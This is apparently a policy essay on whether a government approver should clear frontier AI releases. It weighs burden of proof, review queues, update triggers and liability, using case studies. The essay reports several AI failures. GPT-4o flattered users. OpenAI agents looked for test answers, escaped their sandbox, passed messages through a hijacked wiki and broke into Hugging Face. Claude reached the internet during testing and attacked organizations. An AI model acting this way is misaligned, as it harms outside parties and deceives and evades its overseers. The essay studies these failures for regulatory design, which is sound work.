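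Neither the developer nor the government can show whether the chance is above or below 0.2%, so the outcome depends on which of them bears the burden of proof. An approver that literally required developers to prove safety would refuse every frontier model. In practice, an approver would have to accept evidence short of proof and decide how much is enough.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would bear the burden of proof before a federal judge, so deep uncertainty would nearly always favour release. The News International reports that the draft also bars every other department and official from suspending a model.

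An approver would do better to require stronger evidence when a mistake would be harder to undo. It could accept weaker evidence for releasing a closed model to a small group of vetted partners, because the developer can withdraw the model. It should demand much more before letting a developer publish the weights, because nobody can recall them. Delay has drawbacks too, but an approver can end a delay when better evidence arrives.

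### A model alone or against its rivals

The July FRONTIER text excluded risks from information that was already public in a similar form, but only if people could get it "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could cite a textbook, for example, but not a competitor's model. This partly rejected developers' frequent argument that a release adds little danger because competitors' models can already do the same things. When the government forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws. That reply would not have qualified for the July text's exclusion.

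Whether a model passes can depend on what the approver compares it with. Suppose that existing models create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. A new model would also create a 1% chance if it were the only one available, but because the others already exist, it raises the total only to 1.1%. The new model fails the 0.2% test if it is judged alone but passes if it is judged by the 0.1 percentage points it adds. However, if the approver allows ten such models on this basis, the total chance doubles to 2%.

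Rivals' releases are a better reason for a developer to release a risky model than for an approver to allow it. A company that holds back alone may lose customers without making the world much safer, which is why Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce its own models' risk whatever others did. An approver also decides on the rivals' releases, so it shouldn't excuse one dangerous model by pointing to another that it approved. It could assess the risk each model adds and also limit the total. Rival models are still some reason to allow a release when they are foreign or people have already downloaded their weights, since an American approver can't withdraw them.

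The approver should also measure benefits and risks against the same baseline. A developer shouldn't be able to count all of its model's benefits but only the risks it adds beyond those of rival models.

### Who gets the discretion

The July FRONTIER text shows how a vague standard passes discretion from one party to another. Congress would have set the standard that benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, and left a new Under Secretary of Commerce to apply it when licensing private verifiers. The Under Secretary would have licensed a verifier only after finding its proposed methods adequate to ensure that same standard was met. A few people at the verifier would then have had to decide whether the developer's protections were good enough, much as a few people at the developer do now.

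If the standard is vague, approval only moves discretion from the developer to the approver. A precise rule would leave less discretion, but developers could game the rule or build models that it no longer fits.

Moving this discretion to an outside approver may still be worthwhile. Experts can help estimate the chance of a disaster, but neither they nor a company that profits from the product has any special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept for a better product. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A public approver answers to elected politicians, who can question its decisions or change the law, and courts can overturn its unlawful decisions. A private verifier is less directly accountable to voters, which is a good reason to have it report its findings and let a public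 agency make the decision.

An approver can also hold every developer to the same standard, while Anthropic and OpenAI each apply their own. But outsiders can check this only if the approver publishes its reasons, including which estimates it accepted and why. Later developers could then cite earlier decisions, and the approver would have to explain any change of mind. The officials who dealt with GPT-5.6 in July gave no public reasons for dropping their objection to a broad launch, so the next developer had no precedent to rely on.

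## Whether approval can keep up with changing models

An approver that wrote out careful reasons for each verdict might finish after the developer had replaced the model. Between 5 February and 9 November 2026, Anthropic launched 16 models on 13 dates, or about one launch every 23 days, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). OpenAI launched 20 models on 13 dates by mid-November, according to endoflife.date's volunteer-maintained list, *OpenAI API models* (2026). This count excludes speech models, image models and an alias for whatever model ChatGPT is currently using. Together the two companies averaged more than two launches a month, before counting Google, Meta or xAI.

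Some of these were small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4 nano, which an approver could probably clear quickly. But the larger models changed fast too. Anthropic's Opus line went through five versions in under eight months.

The FDA normally takes 6 to 10 months to review a new drug. If Anthropic had submitted Claude Opus 4.6 for a six-month review on the day it launched, the company would have had three newer versions of Opus ready by the end of the review, and four after ten months. *AI and Health Care*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants lighter regulation, argues similarly that FDA device reviews can take up to a year, so medical software that uses AI may be out of date by the time the agency approves it.

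An AI review could be much shorter than that. But even if each review takes only a week, developers may have to wait months for a verdict.

### How a one-week review becomes a ten-week wait

Suppose an approver can complete four reviews a month, so that each takes about a week on average, and handles them one at a time. Submissions arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. If developers submit *λ* models a month and the approver has capacity for *μ* reviews, queueing theory gives

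average time from submission to verdict = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*) months.

| Submissions a month | Share of the time the approver is busy | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1 month |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 months |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 months |
| 4 or more | 100% | The backlog keeps growing |

Going from 3 submissions to 3.6 adds only 20% more work but makes the wait two and a half times as long, because the approver can't save unused review time for busier weeks. If nobody submits anything in the first half of a month and four developers submit in the second half, the reviewers can't recover the two weeks they lost.

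An approver receiving 3.6 submissions a month would need capacity for 5.6 reviews a month to cut the average wait to half a month, and its reviewers would then be idle more than a third of the time. Making reviews more predictable would also help, which is a practical reason to use standard tests where they exist. If every review took exactly the same time, the average wait at 3.6 submissions a month would fall from 2.5 months to about 1.4.

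Real submissions would probably cluster more than random ones. In September 2026, Anthropic launched models on the 1st, 22nd and 28th, and OpenAI on the 3rd, 22nd and 29th. Those six launches alone would have exceeded the imaginary approver's capacity by half. Rivals also tend to launch close together. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, whose government review had just taken 13 days.

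### What changes between launches

So far the queue contains only new models. Developers also change models they already released, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and *Changelog* (2026) and Anthropic's release notes show.

| What changes | An example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| The trained model | OpenAI replaced the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August |
| System instructions, the standing text a model receives before a conversation | OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational on 22 January |
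| Thinking time, how long a model reasons before it answers | OpenAI shortened two of GPT-5.2 Thinking's settings on 10 January |
| Filters | Anthropic added a new cybersecurity filter to Fable 5 before restoring access on 1 July |
| Tools | Anthropic gave five existing models a tool for operating a web browser on 19 August |
| Access tiers | OpenAI opened two tiers for approved cyber defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 7 August |

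Some of these changes could matter as much as a new model. Claude Opus 4.8 had been on sale for 12 weeks when it became one of the five models that got the browser tool. An approver that had examined it in May could not have tested how it behaved with a tool that didn't exist yet. Similarly, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash generally available on 19 May, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Five weeks later it added a preview of a tool for operating a computer, according to a copy of its changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026).

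Other changes are harmless. In February, OpenAI made two models run about 40% faster without altering their weights. A sensible approver would not want to be told about such a change, except perhaps to confirm that the weights were the same.

Developers also make changes by accident. When OpenAI shortened the two thinking-time settings in January, it unintentionally shortened a third, and took 25 days to restore it. Even if the law requires approval, developers can't submit such changes until they notice them.

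### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI explained the failure a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including one that rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

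OpenAI's automated tests of the combined version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

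OpenAI then chose to launch, putting the test results ahead of the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI doesn't name the people who made the decision. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the experts (Willison (2025)).

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

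It is hard to find an approval trigger that would have caught this update. A rule for new models would have missed it, because OpenAI was still calling the model GPT-4o. A rule based on the total computing power used in training would have missed it too, because that kind of further training adds little to the total. A rule requiring developers to report major modifications would probably also have failed, because OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

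Even an approver that reviewed the update might well have let it through. It would have seen good scores, satisfied users and a few vague complaints about tone. The bills before Congress are mainly about catastrophes, and few officials would have expected a friendlier chatbot to cause one. An approver that interviewed the expert testers might have learned more, but to block the update it would still have had to trust their impressions over the scores.

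Supporters of pre-approval can fairly reply that their laws aren't meant to catch flattery, but a minor update can also weaken the protections they do care about. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags, which mark material that may break its rules. In both cases, OpenAI found the problem by watching how people used the model and limited the harm by quickly restoring the old version.

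### Which changes should need approval

Lawmakers could require approval for every change that affects how a model behaves. Between 10 January and 28 May 2026, OpenAI's release notes list seven changes to the personality, style or thinking time of models already in ChatGPT, or about one and a half a month from one company. If an approver could complete four reviews a month and already received 3.6 new models a month, even one additional update each month would make it fall behind. Its backlog would then grow by about seven submissions a year.

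Most updates would need less work than a new model, but a reviewer would have to examine each one to find that out. If every submission meant a two-month wait, developers would bundle their changes into fewer, larger releases. That would shorten the queue, but each review would be harder, and customers would wait longer for fixes to known flaws.

A narrow rule, by contrast, could miss changes that need review. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have required developers to publish a report with "any new frontier model", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. A month later, the FRONTIER bill extended the duty to any "new or substantially modified" model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). These provisions concern reports, but an approval law would need similar wording. Under the June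 wording, a developer could avoid review by calling a new model an update. The July wording is better, but somebody has to decide what "substantially" means, and the developer would usually decide first because nobody else knows the change is coming.

Such words can stay vague for years. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, and that four years later a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition.

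A broad rule would therefore overwhelm the approver, while a narrow one would leave most changes to the developer. A better rule would count all the changes since the last version the approver examined, instead of judging each one separately. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that harmless-looking changes can do damage in combination. Counting changes together would also make it harder to avoid review by making many small updates, but the developer would still have to keep an honest count.

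### Exemptions and who applies them

The FDA has a promising way to handle updates to medical AI software. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its product, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. The manufacturer initially decides whether a change falls within the plan, and the FDA can check the manufacturer's records later.

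Change plans work best for software with a narrow purpose. The maker of a program that looks for tumours on scans can promise that no update will make it miss more of them. A plan for ChatGPT could include hundreds of such promises and still omit the one that mattered. If OpenAI had written a plan in early 2025, it would probably have used its existing tests, and the flattering version would have passed them. Change plans are still worth copying for routine work such as adjusting filters, if the developer tells the approver each time it uses the plan and the approver retests a random sample.

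The approver could instead review only models that are much more capable than earlier ones, but it would have to choose carefully which earlier model to compare them with. Suppose the law requires review when a model scores more than 10% above the previous release, and each new release scores 8% above the last. After six releases, the score will have risen by 59% without a review. If the law compares each model with the last one the approver reviewed, the second release needs a review.

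The approver could choose the test for such a rule, but the developer would normally run it first and decide whether to submit the model. A capability threshold also misses some changes that increase risk. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as close to Astra in intelligence at a fifth of Astra's standard price per token. Sol might not count as a capability jump, but it would let an attacker with a fixed budget make about five times as many attempts. Adding a browser or loosening a filter might not change the underlying model's score.

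OpenAI's June proposal would approve a model by default if its review missed a deadline, without anyone deciding that the model was safe enough to exempt. With a one-month deadline and 3.6 submissions a month, about one model in eight would go on sale before the imaginary approver had started reviewing it. If September's rate of six a month continued, at least a third would go on sale without a completed review. The approver could examine major submissions first, so that the ones it missed were mostly minor, but it would have to judge which were minor from the developer's description.

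Default approval makes more sense for a small release than for a large one. An AI law could follow the FDA's rule for human trials, which can start if the agency hasn't objected within 30 days. A developer could release a model to a few vetted partners if the regulator hadn't objected by a deadline, but would need explicit approval to sell it to the general public.

Urgent security fixes need an exemption. On 7 October 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted the web addresses that agents in one of its products could open, to reduce the risk that the agents would leak data. Customers should not have had to wait two and a half months for that protection. The developer has to decide what is urgent, at least for the first few hours, and could misuse the exemption to release an ordinary improvement. The law could limit the exemption to new restrictions and to restoring an approved version, and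 require the developer to notify the approver the same day. The approver should still check the new restrictions afterwards, because even a well-meant fix can have side effects.

Exemptions also influence what companies build. The Cato Institute says that OpenAI narrowly tailored ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot, to fit a legal exemption for general wellness software. Cato thinks patients lost out because the product might otherwise have been more useful. That may be right, but the example also suggests that AI developers would design their updates to fit the exemptions in an approval law.

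### The cost and value of delay

If every AI release had to wait two and a half months for approval, people would always be using slightly older models, but they wouldn't fall further behind each year. Critics of pre-approval say that models don't last long enough to justify a wait. Out of Control estimates that a model stays current for 10 to 15 months, so the wait would use up 17% to 25% of that period. That share overstates the loss to users, because the model's replacement would have to wait too.

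The delay could still seriously harm people with an urgent need. Out of Control describes how more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand experimental AIDS treatments. People who defend computer networks may have a similarly urgent need for a new model if attackers already have a comparable one, either from a foreign developer or with downloadable weights. The essay opposes pre-approval but calls it reasonable to give cyber defenders early access to powerful tools.

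Developers have shown that this is practical. Anthropic did it with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme has separate approval for its riskier tier. Suppose an approver cleared a limited release after a week and the general release after two and a half months. The delay would give defenders in the programme about ten weeks to find and fix flaws before most attackers could use the model. A small hospital that wasn't invited would get no head start, so the programme would need to reach well beyond large technology companies.

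Some people want AI to develop more slowly in any case. Larsen and colleagues, for instance, support limits on training partly because these would slow progress. The extra time could help researchers find ways to test and control the next models, and give legislators a chance to respond to the current ones. This argument is serious, but a backlog at an approval office is a poor way to slow AI down, because the length of each delay would depend on how many other companies had submitted models that month, and a safer replacement would wait in the same queue as a more dangerous model.

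Developers could keep using their unreleased models for research, so they might also advance almost as fast as before while the public knew less about what the models could do. If Congress wants a slower pace, it would do better to choose one openly, for example by setting a minimum time between a limited release and a general one, or by limiting development as the SAFE draft would allow. It could then give the approver enough staff to finish its reviews within the minimum time.

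## Decisions that would stay with the developer

Suppose Congress passed the draft SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside each company, and added the MONITOR Act's rule that a developer must wait for explicit approval. Suppose it also gave the approver enough good staff to answer on time. No bill now in Congress is as strict as that combination.

Even then, the developer would keep much of the judgment, for four reasons:

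- The rule has a gap, because it doesn't cover the model, the activity or a harm of that size.
- The rule delegates the decision to the developer on purpose.
- The rule needs interpreting, and the developer is usually the first to see the facts.
- No outsider can act in time.

According to Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but lets them design the measures themselves.

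### Before an application

An approver would rely on the developer's staff to tell it about warning signs. During months of training and testing, the staff see many odd results and dismiss most of them, usually rightly. Evaluators inside the company could look at the same results, but not at all of them. OpenAI had millions of training and test runs to review after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An outside team would need software to choose which runs to read, and the developer would probably have written that software.

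The developer also decides how thoroughly to search its past tests for incidents, and it can't disclose incidents it hasn't found. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own past tests, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

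The developer would also decide whether to apply at all, since an approver couldn't approve a release that nobody had proposed. A developer can drop a model because it would cost too much to run, or keep it for its own researchers. The approver could at least learn which large models exist by requiring companies to register every model trained above a certain size, which would cost little.

### During the review

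The approver can reject a developer's safeguards, but the developer designs them and chooses what to claim about them. A company could claim that its filters would delay a determined amateur for weeks, or that they would stop a skilled attacker altogether. The first claim is easier to prove, and an approver that checks only whether the developer's claim is true might approve safeguards that are too weak.

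An approver could write the claim itself, or even prescribe the filters. It would then need to know as much about designing safeguards as the developer does. It might also be slow to admit that safeguards it had chosen were failing.

### After approval

Once a model is in use, the developer sees the data first and decides what to monitor and when an odd result becomes an incident. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI filed such a report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the takeover happened in the spring, and the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived. Whether a delay is "undue" depends partly on when the company should have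 recognized the event as serious.

Legislators can reduce this discretion by listing events that always count. The list in the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, includes ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and a model hiding its actions from monitoring. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report these events only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A longer list without that exception would cover more events, but officials would have to sort through many reports of minor faults.

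The same bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Getting that order might take a day or longer, so in the first few hours the developer's on-call engineer would have to decide whether to switch the system off.

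### Internal use and smaller harms

Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. The SAFE draft would cover this kind of internal use, but outside review can't come before every run of a model. The approver needs test results to decide whether staff may use a model, so somebody has to run it first, and those tests can themselves be dangerous.

Another bill would give the government more information about developers' internal use of their models but leave decisions about that use to the developers. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let CAISI ask developers how much of their AI research their own models do, including work that no person reviews, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

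Many harms would also fall below the legal threshold. A chatbot that encourages impulsive decisions, as ChatGPT did for a few days in 2025, isn't a catastrophe under any of the bills. Congress could lower the thresholds, but the approver would then have to judge many more kinds of harm, and a government that wanted to control what chatbots say could do so more easily.

| Decision | Why it stays with the developer | Could an outsider take it over? | Main cost of moving it |
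|---|---|---|---|
| Which warning signs to investigate | No outsider can act in time | Partly, with evaluators who see alerts live | Constant access to sensitive systems |
| How hard to test before applying | Delegated | Mostly, if the approver runs its own tests | More expert staff and longer reviews |
| Whether to apply | Gap | Hardly, since a veto can't produce an application | Forcing companies to release models |
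| Which safeguards to offer, and what to claim | Needs interpreting | Partly, if the approver sets the claim | The approver ends up judging its own design |
| What to monitor after release | Delegated | Partly, with required measures | Less privacy for users |
| When an odd result is an incident | Needs interpreting | Mostly, with a list that includes near misses | Many trivial reports |
| Whether to stop in the first hours | No outsider can act in time | Only as a second person able to stop it | Mistaken shutdowns |
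| How to contain internal tests | Gap or delegated | Mostly, with inspections beforehand | Slower research |
| What to do about smaller harms | Gap | Yes, with lower thresholds or other laws | A much broader regulator |

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release and gave access to Project Glasswing, a group meant to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Its members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to WaveSpeed. Anthropic also published a 244-page report on the model. This was its first such report for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

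Under the strict law, Anthropic would have needed approval to give Mythos Preview to its partners, since that is also a release. The decision not to release it more widely would still have been Anthropic's alone. In the table's terms this is a gap, but a law could not sensibly close it. If officials could order a wider release, they could force a company to sell something it considered dangerous, and the next company with such a model might not announce it.

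The choice of partners is easier to hand to outsiders. The White House took part in that choice for GPT-5.6, which risked favouritism. But leaving it to the developer also has drawbacks. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined to discuss Mythos's cyber risks with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. Until then, Europeans who wanted to study the model needed Anthropic's agreement.

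Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available in June, just over a week after it had confidentially filed to go public (Fortune, 2026). An outside approver would have reviewed that release, when Anthropic had the most to gain from going ahead. Approval would have mattered less in April, when the company was giving up sales.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company applied a stricter set of safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, before determining whether the model needed them. It said it might relax them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

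A release review comes too late to change a developer's decisions about which safety research to fund. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. Its policy allowed this, and an outside approver could have required it, but by then the approver could only have insisted on safeguards that already existed. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had started preparing them even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. If Anthropic had waited for an approver's verdict on Opus 4 before starting, it would have had to choose between a weaker product and a long delay.

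The policy required Anthropic to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that this phrase has more than one reasonable interpretation. The company decided against a numerical target because it lacked solid statistics on how likely AI was to help anyone make such a weapon. Instead, it would identify the most likely ways the model could help and put significant obstacles in their way.

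Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it focused on universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. It provisionally left shorter conversations out of its main analysis and admitted that protection was weaker against people who needed only a little help.

The evidence was also open to interpretation. Anthropic had run a public challenge in which people tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four managed all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. But the challenge tested an earlier system. For the released product, Anthropic used smaller filters and aimed for fewer false alarms, and it warned that the new filters might be easier to beat.

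An approver could have accepted all those facts and still demanded better protection in short conversations. The approver, rather than the company, would then have decided what the facts meant. The added protection would probably also have blocked more harmless chemistry and biology questions, since a filter has less information to judge from in a short exchange.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident is the hardest of the three cases for a system of release approval. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models looked for the answers instead of solving the problems, escaped their test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the solutions. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

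| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a closed environment reached the internet. An internal team noticed this kind of activity at about that time. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call advised that the test could continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. |
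| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed more suspicious activity, connected it with Hugging Face and stopped the tests. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

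All four reasons apply here. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule about releases would not have covered it. Existing law mostly left the design of the test environment to OpenAI. On 27 June, the staff on call had to interpret what they were seeing, and they underestimated it. Much of the activity at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Most regulators would need longer than that to hold a meeting.

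The SAFE draft would have done better than a rule about releases, because its evaluators would already have been on site. But evaluators who asked only the leaders responsible for responding to incidents would have been reassured, because those leaders didn't yet understand how the agents were communicating when OpenAI repaired its systems in early July.

A good review of the product might also have missed the danger. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It later found that the normal ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. An approver could therefore have rightly approved GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, for public release while OpenAI was testing a much more dangerous version of it.

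Pre-approval could even increase this risk, because a careful approver would ask for more tests without safeguards. The law should then also cover where those tests take place. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections, and AI developers could do the same before running tests like OpenAI's. After the incident, OpenAI adopted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). An outside rule would also slow research, but it would apply before an accident and to OpenAI's competitors as well.

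Some decisions would have stayed inside OpenAI even with outside approval. The company had recently paused another unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). So OpenAI was willing to stop a misbehaving model, but in June its staff didn't realize they were looking at one.

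### Whether the EU's research exemption applies

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research and testing until a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Küsters calls this gap structural, because the most demanding tests always come before a launch.

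The main argument on the other side is that the Act also covers models used only inside a company. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use in the Union". Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a developer's own model as placed on the market if the developer builds it into such a system. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research, but Pistillo reads this exemption as excluding research aimed at better products. On this reading, the Act would apply to a model that staff in Europe used for everyday coding, even if no customer ever saw it.

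Pistillo calls the question open, and the same recital offers developers an argument because it excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. Even Pistillo's reading leaves out most testing before internal use begins. To apply that reading to OpenAI's prototype, the Commission would have to show that the company was already using the model in the EU, not just testing it.

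The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to MLex (2026). It isn't clear whether this limit applies when the developer intended a closed test but the model got out. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" for an agent that escapes. That is sensible policy, but a court would need to find support for it in the Act's wording.

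OpenAI's position looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the prototype. Sol went on general release on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems, so OpenAI can't easily argue that all its testing of Sol came before the launch. The EU's code of practice also expects developers to assess a covered model's risks throughout its life, including during development. Even if the Commission won a case about Sol, it might still have no power over a prototype that its developer never sells.

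The Commission told MLex in September that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

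### How approval could weaken the developer's judgment

If companies need a permit, their staff may come to treat getting one as the goal. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission found that the industry had come to equate following regulations with safety. The rules were so long and complicated that complying with them took enormous effort, and the commission thought they could even make plants less safe. An AI team that spends the last month before launch preparing documents for an approver has less time to follow up a result that just seems strange.

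Approval could also make developers less candid. Anthropic lost little by writing that it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability in Opus 4, since it could add safeguards and launch anyway. If such a statement might delay a launch by two months, managers would have a reason to ask for a more confident one. This problem would be worst where the evidence is weakest, because a confident conclusion would be hard to disprove.

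Outside approval can also lead each side to leave responsibility to the other. An executive who is uneasy about a model may launch it because government experts approved it, while those experts assume the company would have raised any serious doubts. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of this. Boeing employees knew about a troubling simulator test but apparently never told the FAA.

A permit may also protect the company in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a catheter that burst during a heart procedure, the US Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks most state lawsuits claiming that its design or label was unsafe. A company that follows the terms of its approval is therefore less likely to be held liable for patients' injuries.

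To see how this could affect AI, suppose extra testing costs *c* and would reduce the chance of an accident by *d*. If the accident would do harm *H*, and the developer would have to pay a share *s* of it, the testing saves the company money only if

*c* < *s* × *d* × *H*.

Suppose the tests cost $40 million and reduce the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. A developer that would pay for all the harm saves $50 million on average, so the tests are worthwhile. If approval shields it from half the claims, it saves only $25 million, so it has a financial reason to skip them. The approver could require the tests, but only if it knew about the danger they would reveal.

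Liability does less to prevent the worst disasters, because no company could pay for $1 trillion of damage. A legal shield would therefore weaken incentives most for harms the developer could afford to pay for, such as an attack on another company's servers. Most approval proposals don't cover these smaller harms, so nothing would replace the lost incentive.

### How approval could strengthen it

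Approval could also make it easier for safety staff to win arguments. A tester who wants two more weeks has to persuade a manager with a launch date. Under pre-approval, the tester could argue that the approver will find the same problem and send the application back. OpenAI might have hesitated to launch the flattering version of GPT-4o if it had needed to show an outsider its expert testers' comments.

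Even after a regulator in Europe approves a medicine, a named employee of the manufacturer still has to judge each batch. This "qualified person" certifies that the batch meets the terms of the medicine's approval before the company sells it. A manager who wants to sell a doubtful batch needs the signature of this employee, who could face disciplinary action for giving it.

A common rule would also reduce developers' fear of losing to a less careful rival. Many people in the industry seem to want help with this. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. They were asking for ways to slow the whole field rather than for approval of individual releases, but a company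 that waits for an approver also needs to know that its competitors are waiting.

The nuclear industry gives some reason to hope that AI developers would keep judging safety for themselves even if they needed outside approval. American nuclear operators already needed a federal licence, but after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island they also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. They knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. However, they only began to judge their own safety this seriously after the accident.

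Drug law shows that approval doesn't have to protect a company from lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld an award to a musician who had lost part of an arm after a drug injection. The FDA had approved the drug and its label, but the court held that the manufacturer remained responsible for keeping its warnings adequate. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most American lawsuits over Vioxx, another FDA-approved drug.

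Liability didn't make Merck act quickly, though. A clinical trial raised concerns about heart attacks in 2000, but the company didn't withdraw Vioxx until 2004. Lawsuits work slowly, and a company can persuade itself that an ambiguous result is harmless. Lawsuits are a useful addition to approval, but they can't make a company recognize a danger in time.

These examples suggest that the effect of approval depends a lot on how legislators write the law. Congress could specify in the SAFE draft's liability rule that approval is no defence. It could also require a named official at the developer to sign a verdict on each model before the approver announces its own, and to attach any objections from staff. That official should also answer for models the company uses only internally, because a rule limited to released models would not have required anyone to sign for the prototype that broke into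 Hugging Face.
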